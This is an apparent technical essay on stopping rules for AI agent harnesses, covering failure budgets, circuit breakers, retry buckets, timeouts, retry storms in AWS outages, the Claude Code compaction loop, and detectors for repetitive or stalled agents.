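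Real failures also cluster, which the formula ignores. An agent that makes a call every few seconds can hit five failures in a row during a 30-second outage and then carry on normally. A team can allow for this by finding the longest streak of failures in each of its past successful runs and setting the limit above nearly all of them. As with retry limits, some runs need a looser limit while the team collects this data.

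Total counts still make sense where each failure does lasting harm. If a bank locks an account after five wrong passwords, the agent's budget is at most four wrong passwords, whether it makes 40 calls or 5,000. Consecutive counts suit faults that a working agent rarely repeats. Barbaste and colleagues found an example in Mini-SWE-Agent, whose version 2.4 added a rule that aborts the run after a set number of malformed replies in a row. A well-formed reply is good evidence that the model can still use the format, so it is reasonable to reset the count after one.

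For most other purposes, I expect two rules to work better together than either would alone. A low limit on consecutive failures catches outages, and a limit on the share of recent calls that failed catches runs that alternate between success and failure.

 

### Circuit breakers and the objection to them

A budget can also apply to one service rather than to the whole run. A circuit breaker is a switch that opens after too many recent calls to a service have failed. While it is open, each call returns an error at once without reaching the service. After a while the breaker lets a few test calls through, and it closes again if they succeed. This saves the caller from waiting on calls that are bound to fail, and a program can often continue without the service.

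Brooker argues in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* that breakers turn partial failures into complete ones. Large services divide their work so that one part can fail while the rest keep running. Brooker's example is a database that splits customers across three machines by the first letter of their names (A–H, I–R and S–Z). If a rush of customers overloads the A–H machine, calls about Aaron fail while calls about Tracy still work. Opening the breaker would needlessly block the calls about Tracy, but leaving it closed would help no one. To behave correctly, the breaker would have to predict whether each call will work, which it may not be able to do from the failures of other calls.

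One option is to use a separate breaker for each part of the service. Brooker objects that clients usually don't know how a service divides its work, and mostly shouldn't. Agents are in a slightly better position because some divisions are visible in the call. If three websites are down, a breaker for each site would block only those three, while a breaker on the whole web-browsing tool would block every site. Neither breaker helps when only some pages of one site are failing. The service could also name the overloaded part in its error message, but that depends on its developers.

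Several of Brooker's readers suggested letting the breaker block only retries instead. Every first attempt still goes through, so Tracy's call succeeds, and Aaron's fails once instead of four times. But first attempts continue to load a failing service, which matters when the load is what keeps it down.

When a circuit breaker blocks an agent's call, the run continues. The model receives the error and may find another route, such as a second search engine. If there is none, it can keep requesting the blocked service. Each request takes another model call, which costs money even though the blocked call doesn't, so blocked calls should count against the run's own budget.

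### The retry bucket

The main alternative to a breaker is a retry bucket, which engineers usually call a token bucket. It is a counter that goes up with each success and down with each retry. In a common version, each success adds 0.1, up to a maximum, and each retry subtracts 1. When the counter is below 1, the client still sends new requests but doesn't retry failed ones.

In the long run, this allows at most one retry for every ten successes. Suppose the client retries each failed call up to three times. While fewer than about 9% of attempts fail, successes refill the bucket faster than retries drain it, so the bucket doesn't limit retries. If half of all attempts fail, an empty bucket refills only fast enough for about one retry per 19 calls, and in a complete outage it doesn't refill at all.

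Brooker's *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* simulated both mechanisms. In the simulation, 100 independent clients called a single service that failed calls at random. The clients used one of four strategies: no retries, three retries, three retries with a bucket, or three retries with a breaker that blocked only retries. Brooker measured the clients' success rate and the load on the service as the failure rate rose.

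Without retries, the success rate fell as fast as the failure rate rose, and the service received no extra calls. Three unrestricted retries gave the best success rate but the heaviest load, up to four times the normal number of calls when everything failed. The breaker matched the success rate of three retries at low failure rates, then dropped to the level of no retries. It began to trip at about half the intended failure rate because each client estimated that rate from only its own few calls. The bucket changed more gradually and seemed to do better at low failure rates, but it added some load at high ones.

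Brooker then divided the same total number of requests among 10, 100 and 1,000 clients, so each client sent fewer requests as the number of clients grew. The breakers increasingly tripped too early, and their results approached those of no retries. The buckets started full and increasingly drained too slowly, so their results approached those of unrestricted retries.

Suppose that a breaker trips when 30% of a client's calls have failed and that the true failure rate is 10%. About 7% of clients will have at least three failures in their first ten calls, which will trip their breakers by chance. Almost no clients will have 30 failures in their first 100 calls. The problem with buckets is the starting balance. If each client starts with 10 units, ten clients can make 100 retries before the limit has any effect, while 1,000 clients can make 10,000 against the same service.

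The simulation's failures are random, and its service doesn't become slower or less reliable under load, so it can't show whether either mechanism prevents an overload. But the effect of client size, which is the result that matters most for agents, doesn't depend on that.

### Sizing a bucket for one run

Common bucket sizes are meant for clients that make far more calls than a run of 40. Amazon's *token_bucket.rs*, a source file from AWS's development kit for the Rust language, gives each bucket 500 units by default. An ordinary retry uses 5 units, and a retry after a transient fault such as a timeout uses 10. With two retries per call, a run of 40 calls can make at most 80 retries, which use 400 units at 5 units each, so the bucket never empties even if every call fails. At 10 units each, it would empty after 50 retries, or 25 calls that fail completely. The file also lists a newer figure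 of 14 units, at which the bucket would run out during the 18th such call. If only a tenth of the calls in a run fail, the bucket would not run out at any of these rates.

The bucket therefore has to be smaller, or several runs have to share one. In AWS's SDK, all operations in the same group share a bucket by default, and a developer can give one workload its own. If 200 agents call the same service, a shared bucket reflects all of their calls and empties quickly in an outage. Brooker notes that sharing a bucket between separate clients adds considerable complexity, since they have to find and communicate with each other. Agents that already send their calls through one gateway avoid most of this complexity, because the gateway can keep the count.

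But sharing a bucket brings back the problem of the fast-failing test suite, since one stuck agent can drain it for the other agents. Using a small bucket for each run and a shared one for each service limits both kinds of damage.

The same device can serve as a failure budget for the whole run. Each failure removes 1 unit from the bucket, each success adds *c* units, and the run stops when the bucket is empty. The bucket breaks even when the share of failed calls is *c* / (1 + *c*). With *c* = 0.1, this share is 9%, so a healthy agent that fails 10% of the time would slowly empty the bucket, and a long enough run would always end in a false abort. With *c* = 0.25, the break-even share is 20%.

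If the bucket holds 10 units and *c* is 0.25, a complete outage stops the run after 10 calls, and the agent that alternates between successful edits and failed tests stops after 26. A healthy run of 500 calls with 10% failures has less than a 0.3% chance of a false abort. The two settings are fairly easy to choose because *c* determines the share of failures that the run can sustain, and the capacity determines how large a burst of failures it can survive.

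### The Claude Code compaction loop

Claude Code provides the best-documented case of a missing failure budget. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation nears that limit, Claude Code has the model summarize it and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, starts automatically at about 167,000 tokens for a model with a 200,000-token limit.

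Sometimes compaction failed, for instance because the conversation was full of material that the model couldn't shorten. The conversation then stayed above the threshold, so the next turn triggered another attempt, which failed in the same way. According to *Auto-Compaction*, an analysis of the program's source code, a developer's comment dated 10 March 2026 recorded 1,279 sessions with at least 50 failures in a row, including one with 3,272. The developer estimated that these attempts wasted about 250,000 calls a day worldwide.

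These figures come from leaked code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in a routine update at the end of March 2026, and outsiders used it to reconstruct the source. *Inside Claude Code* says an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the leak. *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026), a separate reading of the code, gives the same figures. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published them itself, but its public change log confirms the fault and the fix. Version 2.1.76, released on 14 March, stopped automatic compaction from retrying indefinitely by limiting it to three attempts.

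The fix took fewer than 20 lines of code. After three consecutive failures, the harness stops attempting automatic compaction for the rest of the session, though the user can still start a compaction by hand. In the 1,279 sessions alone, this limit would have prevented at least 60,000 failed attempts.

A retry limit on each compaction wouldn't have been enough. The leaked code has one, which allows three retries when the summary request is itself too long. But each turn starts a new compaction with another three retries, so only a count that persists across turns can end the loop.

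Three failures in a row is a sensible limit here because compactions are infrequent and rarely fail by chance, although the same limit would halt 36% of the healthy 500-call runs above. *Auto-Compaction* reports one such fault, in which the model tries to use a tool instead of writing the summary. It affected 2.79% of attempts with Claude Sonnet 4.6 before Anthropic strengthened the instructions. At that rate, any given three consecutive attempts would all fail about once in 46,000 times. An outage could still cause three quick failures, and the session would then lose automatic compaction permanently. Anthropic calls the mechanism a circuit breaker, but it never lets a later attempt through as a test, so it is a count of consecutive failures.

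The fix did not stop a related loop. In some sessions compaction succeeded, but the conversation immediately filled up again, so the harness compacted it again. Because every call succeeded, the failure count stayed at zero, so a new rule had to check whether the summary had freed any lasting space. Version 2.1.89, released on 1 April, stops with an error when the conversation refills this way three times in a row.

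## Timeouts and retry storms: when a limit keeps the failure going

Retry limits and failure budgets count failed calls, so they miss a call that never returns. A timeout, the halting rule for one piece of work, ends the wait after a set time so that the call can be counted as failed.

Like any other limit, a timeout can be too short or too long, but one that is too short can also create new work. Suppose a database query takes 130 seconds, but the agent's tool gives up after 120 and sends it again. After four attempts, the tool has waited eight minutes and has no result. Unless something cancels the abandoned queries, the database finishes all four, doing 520 seconds of work on results that nobody receives. Other queries wait behind these, and some of them now take more than 120 seconds too, so their callers also retry. Together, the callers produce a runaway even though each one obeys its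 own limits.

### How a short dip becomes a lasting overload

A metastable failure is an overload that keeps itself going after its original cause has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines 22 of these failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade were metastable failures.

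In the slides for the paper, Huang and colleagues give a simple example:

1. A service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700.
2. Background work cuts its capacity to 600. A queue builds up, and requests start to time out.
3. The clients retry, which raises the load to 1,400.
4. The background work ends and capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400.

In step 4 the server is fully busy but does almost no useful work. Its queue grows by 400 requests a second. Once the queue takes longer to clear than the clients will wait, every reply arrives after its client has timed out, so every request leads to a retry.

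Now suppose the clients limit their retries to 10% of first attempts, for example with a retry bucket. The load never exceeds 770 requests a second. During the dip the queue still grows, by up to 170 requests a second, but afterwards the server has 230 a second to spare. A dip of one minute leaves a backlog of at most 10,200 requests, which the server clears in about 44 seconds.

Huang and colleagues prove a general condition for recovery. A service always recovers once the cause has gone if its normal load is below:

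*C* / (*w*_L × *w*_C)

*C* is the normal capacity, *w*_L is the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the load, and *w*_C is the largest factor by which feedback can reduce capacity, which is 1 in the example. With one retry per request, *w*_L is 2, so the safe load is 500 and a service carrying 700 is vulnerable. With the 10% limit, *w*_L is 1.1 and the safe load rises to 909. The three nested retry loops from the section on retry limits, which turned one call into 27, would lower the safe load to 37.

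Whether a service running above its safe load fails depends on the size and length of the disturbance. Huang and colleagues sent about 6,200 requests a second to MongoDB, a widely used database, with a three-second timeout and up to four retries, then briefly cut the main server's processor capacity. The database recovered from a 78% cut that lasted ten seconds, but it never recovered from an 80% cut of the same length. Attempts rose to about 20,000 a second, while successful requests fell by roughly 90%. The database did recover when the 80% cut lasted nine seconds, or when the load was 30% lower. Differences this small make the danger hard to find by trial and error.

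### Predicting which services get stuck

Researchers have since tried to find these tipping points before they cause an outage. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a service that received five requests a second and could handle ten. Clients waited five seconds for a response before retrying, up to five times. After a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second, the service failed to recover in the remaining half hour if its queue could hold 150 requests, but recovered if the limit was 35. Spare capacity alone is therefore weak protection, and a long queue can prevent recovery.

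The simulation serves as a check on a faster mathematical model, which tracks only the number of requests in the queue and the number waiting to retry. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, develop the model to estimate recovery times. In their main example, 9.5 requests a second arrive at a server that can handle ten, and the timeout is nine seconds. The service is prone to getting stuck whenever the queue limit exceeds about 90, but it recovers quickly if arrivals are cut to eight a second. They also prove that a full queue in their model always drains eventually, so "stuck" means that recovery takes a very long time. For two connected servers modelled on an industrial service, the time scale for recovery was 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months.

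In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for the cause of these failures in the interactions between parts of a system. A server reduces its backlog by working through its queue, and a client reduces its own by resending unanswered requests. But each resend lengthens the server's queue, and each reply to an outdated retry does not shorten the client's list of unanswered requests. They prove that, under their model's assumptions, a metastable failure requires a cycle of such harmful interactions, so engineers who map the interactions and find no cycle can rule the failure out.

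Even if there is a cycle, changing the order of work can prevent the failure. In the model, exponential backoff removes the retry storm. Serving first requests before retries also removes it, without backoff's extra delay. A finite retry limit doesn't remove the danger by itself. This fits Huang and colleagues' formula, in which a lower limit raises the safe load, but a busy service may still exceed it. *RetryGuard* (2025) suggests that software can apply such controls automatically. It describes a system that suppresses retries when they are doing harm, and reports that the system reduced the size of the storm by 98% in a test on AWS.

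### DynamoDB in September 2015

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a timeout that had become too short without anyone changing it. The DynamoDB database spreads its customers' tables over many storage servers. Each server regularly queries a central metadata service to find out which pieces of data it should hold. If the response doesn't arrive in time, the server stops accepting customers' requests and queries the service again.

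In the months before the outage, customers had rapidly adopted a new indexing feature that made these responses much larger, and some had come to take nearly as long to prepare as the limit allowed. At 2:19 a.m. on 20 September, a brief network fault caused many storage servers to send requests at once. The metadata service slowed down, the largest responses missed the deadline, and the servers waiting for them withdrew from service and retried. The retries slowed the metadata service further, so storage servers unaffected by the network fault missed their routine checks and withdrew as well. By 2:37 a.m., about 55% of customers' requests were failing.

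Engineers tried to add capacity, but the metadata service was too overloaded to process their administrative commands. At 5:06 a.m. they paused requests to it, which cut the retries enough for the commands to get through. Most customers could work normally again by 7:10. AWS later added capacity, made the storage servers send requests less often, and allowed more time for each response. It also began monitoring the size of the responses, which would have revealed the shrinking margin.

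The equivalent for an agent is a model-call timeout that a team sets while conversations are short. As runs get longer, each call includes more text and takes more time, until a small slowdown pushes many calls past the limit at once.

### EC2 leases in October 2025

Ten years later, a similar loop delayed the recovery from another DynamoDB outage. The outage began at 11:48 p.m. on 19 October, when an error in automated address management made DynamoDB unreachable. This also affected EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines (AWS, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, 2025). EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes through a check that depends on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was down, leases gradually expired. Running virtual machines kept working, but EC2 couldn't start new ones on a server without a lease.

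When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m., the management software began to renew the leases, but there were so many that the attempts timed out before finishing. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue, and the software stopped making progress. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this. At 4:14 engineers throttled incoming work and began restarting some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again, three hours after the original fault ended.

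Restarting the machines discarded queued work, but the queue was full of attempts that would have expired anyway. AWS has since planned to test this recovery process and to throttle the system that distributes network settings according to the length of its queue. Such a throttle responds directly to the backlog, whereas a fixed rate limit can let in too much work when each task takes far longer than usual.

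### Capping what one rule may remove

The delayed leases caused a second kind of failure the same morning. EC2 had a backlog of network settings to distribute, so new virtual machines started before their connections worked. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over groups of machines, use health checks to find and remove broken machines. Checks failed on machines that were healthy but not yet fully connected, then passed, then failed again, so the system kept removing machines and putting them back.

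This flickering overloaded the health-check system. Its checks ran late, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took capacity out of service in entire data-centre zones, leaving some applications with too few machines for their traffic. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy machines back and resolved the connection errors. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

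A rule that halts agents needs a similar cap if it relies on an indirect signal. Suppose 200 agents are running, and a watchdog program stops any agent that doesn't answer a status check within a minute. If the watchdog loses its own network connection, it will stop all 200. If it normally stops one agent every ten minutes and agents fail independently, the chance of 11 justified stops in ten minutes is about one in 100 million, so a cap of ten stops per ten minutes would almost never block a correct decision. A larger burst means that either the check is broken or the agents share a problem. In both cases, the harness can hold back new launches, and an engineer can decide whether to stop the agents that are still running.

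The cap lets real runaways continue while the engineer investigates. It makes sense for health checks and similar guesses about an agent's condition, but much less sense for a spending ceiling, where the harness measures the harm directly.

### Thousands of agents and one model provider

Calls to a language model take longer and use more computing power than ordinary web requests, so abandoned ones waste more. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested the effect on vLLM, an open-source program that runs language models on a server. Their main setup ran a small model on one graphics processor and could handle 2.78 calls a second, with prompts of about 12,000 tokens. Calls arrived at 60% of capacity, except during a 107-second burst at 2.7 times capacity. Clients gave up after 120 seconds and, in tests that allowed retries, retried up to three times.

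The table shows what happened to the calls that arrived in the 12 minutes after the burst.

| Retries | Server cancels abandoned calls | Calls eventually answered | Recovery within 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | No | 72–75% | Yes, after 8–9 minutes |
| Off | Yes | 89–91% | Yes, after 6 minutes |
| On | No | None | No |
| On | Yes | 13–15% | No |

Cancelling calls whose clients had left did not end the failure, because each retry joined the back of a queue about 120 seconds long. The retry typically reached the processor less than half a second before its deadline, so the client gave up again soon after the server began reading the prompt. Calls that the server later cancelled took up 79–85% of its prompt processing.

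Two other controls did restore service. The first was a budget that limited retries to 10% of first attempts. It restored service for calls made after the burst, but only about half of the calls made during the burst ever got an answer, no more than without any control. The second control attached each retry to the original call, which was still running or waiting on the server, so the retry added no work. Every call then got an answer, although almost half of the answers to calls from the burst took more than 120 seconds. Attaching retries suits agents well, because an agent that can't continue without an answer is better off with a late one than with none. However, the server must keep abandoned calls for a short while so that retries have something to attach to. Service didn't recover when the server cancelled them immediately, but it did when the server waited ten seconds.

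Zhang and Wang sent new calls on a fixed schedule, whereas an agent usually waits for one answer before making the next call, which limits the length of the queue. If *N* agents each have at most one call outstanding and the server drops abandoned calls, the last call in the queue waits at most *N* / *C* seconds, where *C* is the server's capacity in calls per second. Timeouts can't start a storm if this wait is shorter than the timeout. With a capacity of 2.78 calls a second and a timeout of 120 seconds, that allows about 330 agents. With 2,000 agents, the last call would wait 12 minutes. This worst case is realistic just after an outage, when every agent has a call waiting. It comes sooner if agents make several calls in parallel or if a scheduler replaces each failed agent with a new one.

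Switching to a second provider can move the retry storm there. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes 100 simultaneous requests that move to a backup provider with a limit such as 15 requests a minute. If each refused request repeats after exactly two seconds, the backup receives up to 3,000 requests a minute. In the test, the backup stayed unavailable and the routing software crashed. The recommended fix is jitter, but even 100 evenly spaced requests would take almost seven minutes at that limit, so a harness also has to hold some agents back.

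OpenAI's incident reports come closest to documenting such a storm at a real provider. During an overload of its model servers, OpenAI rejected some of the load and disabled certain retries to stop them from amplifying the problem. In another incident, a brief fault overloaded the system that authorises ChatGPT requests, and OpenAI found that retries, caching and routing made it worse and kept the service from recovering. In a third, logins failed and OpenAI saw clients' retries add load to other services. The clients included people using ChatGPT, so these incidents are evidence about retry storms at a model provider rather than about agents in particular.

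### Choosing the timeout and the queue limit

A sensible starting point for a timeout is a high percentile of measured completion times. Suppose that 99% of a tool's successful calls finish within 20 seconds and 99.9% within 45. A 20-second timeout cuts off one good call in 100. In a run of 200 good calls, the chance of cutting off at least one is 87%, compared with 18% for a 45-second timeout. The longer timeout adds 25 seconds whenever a call hangs. If one call in 1,000 hangs, that adds an average of five seconds to the run, which is usually worth accepting to cut off fewer good calls.

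Measured call times can mislead in two ways. As with retry limits, the logs stop at the current timeout, so a team has to let some calls run longer to see how long they would take. Times from quiet days are also a poor guide to recovery from an outage, when calls pile up. In Zhang and Wang's setup, a typical call took 4.5 seconds under light load, and a timeout 27 times as long still led to collapse. Recovery depended on whether the backlog cleared within the timeout. All three models they tested recovered from a backlog of about 54 seconds, and none did from one of 182 seconds.

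If the same work needs 130 seconds every time, a 120-second timeout will fail on every attempt, so the second attempt should get longer. Doubling the timeout after each failure keeps the total time, apart from any pauses between attempts, below three times what the work itself needs. Earlier versions of Claude Code gave the first attempt and the retry the same deadline, but the retry now gets a much longer one. According to Anthropic, the first deadline for any sign of a response grows by one second for every 32 kilobytes in the request, which allows for long conversations. On most connections the retry then waits just under ten minutes by default, long enough to outlast a network gateway that holds back the response until the model has finished. If the retry also times out, Claude Code normally ends the turn, which limits the time lost to a dead connection.

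For responses that arrive piece by piece, a limit on the wait between pieces is often better than a limit on total time. The default timeout in OpenAI's Python library allows 600 seconds between pieces, so a slow response that keeps arriving never reaches it. A timeout that contains other timeouts needs to be long enough to cover them all. In Klymenko's test, Spring AI took 243 seconds to fail, so a 120-second limit on the tool containing it would have expired about halfway through.

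Work should have a short timeout if the caller can continue without it. During the 2015 outage, logging in to AWS's web console involved a call that relied on DynamoDB but didn't need to succeed. The call's timeout was so long that it delayed each login by tens of seconds. AWS concluded that the call should have failed quickly and let the login continue.

The queue limit follows from the timeout. A full queue of *Q* requests takes *Q* / *C* seconds to clear, so if *Q* is larger than *C* times the timeout, the server answers the last requests too late. The three studies that varied the queue limit fit this calculation fairly well:

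| Study | Capacity × timeout | Result with a long queue | Result with a shorter queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaacs and colleagues | 10 × 5 = 50 | 150: stuck | 35: recovered |
| Alvaro and colleagues | 10 × 9 = 90 | Above 90: prone to getting stuck | From about 75: recovery already slows sharply |
| Zhang and Wang | 2.81 × 120 ≈ 338 | 338: recovered in two of four runs | 100: recovered in both runs |

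The limit should be well below the product, since trouble starts before the queue reaches that length. Half the product would be a reasonable first value to test. But a shorter queue turns more callers away during a burst. With a limit of 100, Zhang and Wang's server answered 41% of the calls made during the burst, compared with 52% with no limit. A team that buys access to a model can't set the provider's queue limit, but it can use the same calculation to limit how many calls its own agents have waiting at once.

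## Repetition and progress: telling a stuck agent from a busy one

An agent can get past every limit described so far if its calls succeed quickly. *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a user's report on Google's developer forum, describes a model that kept calling the same tool after each call succeeded, in some cases for 37 hours. The user's app ran up more than £400 in one day. A few minutes after one of these loops, the same prompt finished in seconds.

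To stop a stuck agent, the harness has to examine what the agent is doing. Repetition means the agent takes an action it has already taken. Lack of progress means the state that matters for the task, such as the set of passing tests, isn't improving.

Whether an agent repeats itself doesn't reliably show whether it is stuck. An agent waiting for a 20-minute build repeats the same status check while the build progresses. An agent looking for a function that doesn't exist can word each search differently, so it makes no progress even though it never repeats a call.

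Repetition is still evidence of trouble, at least in some kinds of work. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) models runs as sequences of states and counts how often each run loops back to an earlier state. In two sets of coding runs, the failed runs had 1.4 and 2.2 times as many loops as the successful ones. On WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, the successful runs had more loops than the failed ones (9.9 against 6.4), perhaps because browsing often means going back to a menu or a list of results.

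*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts a step as repeated if the agent has already taken the same action in the same state at least twice. Repeated steps made up 48%, 88% and 77% of steps in failed tasks on three benchmarks. Successful runs also contained repeats, so the paper uses repetition as a cue to give the agent help, not as proof that the run has failed.

### A detector, step by step

Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes a detector in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. Bui added it after seeing agents call the same tool with identical arguments over and over, for example to read a file that didn't exist. It works as follows:

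1. When the model requests a tool call, the harness computes a hash of the tool's name and arguments. A hash is a short fingerprint, and identical inputs always produce the same one.
2. The harness adds the fingerprint to a list of the last 20 calls.
3. If any fingerprint appears three or more times in the list, the harness skips the tool calls for that turn. It adds a warning to the conversation that the agent is repeating itself and should try a different approach.
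4. If the same fingerprint recurs after the warning, the harness pauses and asks the user whether to allow the action or break the loop. "Allow" permits the action once, and "Break" sends the model guidance and resets the loop.

Bui includes the pause because a model can ignore a warning but can't continue while the harness is blocking its calls. In an unattended run, nobody can answer the question, so the second stage has to end the run. koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, part of another coding agent's source code, sends the model a message at the first detection and ends the run at the second.

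The length of the list determines which cycles the detector can catch. Suppose the agent goes round a cycle of *L* different calls. The *k*th copy of a call comes (*k* − 1) × *L* calls after the first, so a list of *W* calls contains all *k* copies only if:

(*k* − 1) × *L* + 1 ≤ *W*

With *k* = 3 and *W* = 20, OpenDev's detector can catch cycles of up to nine calls.

The same breadth causes false alarms. In the discount example, suppose the agent runs the test, opens the pricing file, edits it, reruns the test, then edits the file and reruns the test again. The third test run is only the sixth call, but by Bui's description the harness would skip it. The agent would get a warning to try something else just when it needed to check its latest fix.

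### Thresholds in other harnesses

The table compares OpenDev with four other harnesses. The figures for Gemini CLI come from Barbaste and colleagues. OpenHands' *Stuck Detector* and OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* document those products' defaults, and *loop_detection.go* is a source file from the coding agent Crush.

| Harness | What it compares | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenDev | Tool and arguments | 3 in the last 20 calls |
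| Gemini CLI | Tool and arguments, or the text of the reply | 5 identical calls or 10 identical pieces of text |
| OpenHands | Action, stated reasoning and result | 4 identical pairs of action and result, or 3 if the action causes errors |
| Crush | Tool, arguments and result | More than 5 in the last 10 steps |
| OpenClaw | Tool and arguments for a warning; the result as well for a block | Warning at 10, block at 20 |

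These numbers mean little without the definitions in the middle column. OpenHands has a low threshold but a strict definition of a repeat, so two runs of the same command don't match if the agent's reasoning is worded differently. Detectors also differ in how they count parallel calls. Koda's detector counts five identical calls in a single reply as five repeats, while OpenRouter's *Doom-loop detection*, a feature of the company's toolkit for building agents, counts them as one. OpenRouter reasons that a call is a repeat only if the model has already seen the result of the previous one.

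The thresholds have no more experimental support than the step caps. According to a comment in Koda's code, its developers chose a threshold of five to match Gemini CLI. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) concludes that a detector's definition can carry over to new tasks, but that its threshold needs checking on each. The paper's detector for search loops flagged 45% of runs on one coding benchmark and 65% on another, and on both it flagged failed runs more often than successful ones. Flags from its detector for switching back and forth between tools were associated with failure on the first benchmark and with success on the second.

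Some developers doubt that the best models need a detector. Barbaste and colleagues found none in Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenClaw has one, but it is off by default, and the documentation recommends it for smaller models because flagship models rarely need it. The need seems to vary by model. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model made an identical call for at least three turns in a row in 12.4% of its samples.

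OpenClaw keeps one narrow check on by default. After compacting a conversation and retrying, it compares the next three tool calls and aborts the run if all three have the same tool, arguments and result. This condition is so specific that a false abort is unlikely, and the check prevents a loop like the repeated compactions in Claude Code.

### Four hard cases

A detector can avoid many false alarms by comparing results as well as calls. In *DeLoop*'s (2026) definition of a loop, a step is a repeat only if the agent has made the same call before and received the same result. In its example, an agent counting clusters of servers on a grid searches for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it has found, so it gets the same coordinates each time. If a search had returned a new server, that call would not have counted as a repeat.

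Comparing results helps with each of the following cases, but none of them is fully solved by it:

| Case | When comparing results helps | What else the harness needs |
|---|---|---|
| Polling a slow build | The status changes between checks | A waiting tool with a timeout |
| Alternating between two actions | The results show whether the actions achieve anything new | A long enough list of recent calls |
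| Rewording the same search | Different wordings return the same pages | A task measure if the pages are new but useless |
| Rerunning a test after an edit | The edit changes the test's output | A count that restarts after edits, and a task measure |

When an agent polls a build and successive checks return "62% complete" and "64% complete", the repetition detector doesn't trigger because the results differ. If the checks return only "running", polling every 30 seconds produces about 40 identical results during a 20-minute build. A limit of four identical results would stop the agent 90 seconds after its first check.

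Details that always change cause the opposite problem. A failed command may print a new process number each time, which makes every result look new. OpenClaw therefore ignores process numbers and durations when it compares commands, and it has a separate detector for known polling tools. It is simpler to give the agent a tool that returns only when the build finishes or a timeout expires. The agent then has no reason to repeat itself, which saves the cost of 40 model calls.

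Koda's rule counts only consecutive identical calls, so it misses an agent that alternates between two calls. Crush's rule also misses this pattern, because it requires more than five identical steps in a window of ten, and alternation produces only five of each. OpenDev's detector would trigger on the fifth call. OpenHands has a separate rule for alternating pairs, with a threshold of six cycles, but it won't match a cycle of three actions.

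Neither a retry counter nor a hash of the call will detect a search that an agent repeats in different words. If the reworded searches return the same pages, the harness can detect the repetition by comparing the results alone.

Other tools need a rule for which differences between calls matter. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) extracts the name of the test from each command, so three commands that start the same test in different ways count as one. OpenRouter lets developers choose which inputs to compare for each tool, so they can also exclude a timestamp that the model updates on every call.

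A harness can also compare meanings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests converting recent actions into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and flagging consecutive actions whose similarity exceeds 0.95. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a second model as a judge. When an agent submits three or more answers in a row without doing any other work, the judge checks whether they all mean the same thing. If they do, the harness ends the run.

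Looser comparisons can flag legitimate work as a loop. Gemini CLI's second check, in which a model reads the recent turns of a long run, was flagging agents that made similar edits to many files. SandyTao520 (2026), in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*, traced the errors partly to the model not being given the user's request and having no instruction to compare file names. The fix, merged in March 2026, supplied the original request and added instructions not to flag batch edits or repeated builds. It also moved the first check from turn 30 to turn 40 and increased the default interval between checks from 3 turns to 10.

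If a bug has two causes and the agent fixes one, rerunning the test may print the same error as before, so comparing results can't show whether the agent is stuck. The count of repeated runs should instead restart after each edit, as with retry limits. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* similarly describes a stall as rerunning tests, without changing the code, after they have already given a clear result.

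But restarting the count also hides the runaway agent that can't reach its database, because that agent edits the pricing file before every test run and its count never gets past one. To tell it apart from an agent working through a difficult bug, the harness has to measure whether the edits are achieving anything.

### Measuring progress

A progress test needs a number that should improve as the task nears completion, such as the count of passing tests, processed records or completed subtasks. The usual rule stops the run when the best value so far hasn't improved for *N* steps, where *N* is often called the patience.

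Comparing each value with the best so far, rather than with the previous value, prevents an agent from getting more time by breaking something and repairing it. But the patience has to be long enough for work that gets worse before it gets better. Suppose six tests fail at the start of a run, and 6, 9, 8, 5 and 0 tests fail after successive edits. With a patience of three edits, the harness stops the run after the third edit, just before the edit that would have reduced the failures to five. With a patience of four, the run continues until no tests fail.

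As with limits on consecutive failures, a team can set *N* from its past successful runs, using the longest gap between improvements. Counting edits makes more sense than counting turns, since an agent may spend 20 turns reading code before it changes anything. But an agent that only reads would then never reach the limit, so it needs a separate rule. The detector in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) has one for agents that reread the same material without editing.

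A similar rule can apply to written work, which has no test suite. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) studies loops in which one model drafts an answer and another criticises it. The loop stops when successive drafts no longer change in meaning and their measured quality stops improving. An ideal selector that always picked the best draft from the whole run scored 0.115 higher on the study's quality measure than any practical stopping rule, because the last draft is often not the best. A harness should therefore save the best draft so far and return it when it stops the run.

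### Long loops that undo their own work

Saving the best version matters in software too, because an agent can break one feature while adding another. *LOOPSBENCH* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens across 112 long programming tasks. The tasks are built from more than 5,300 smaller units, some of which depend on others, and each unit has its own tests. Once an agent completes a unit, the benchmark keeps running that unit's tests on later versions of the code to detect whether the agent has broken it.

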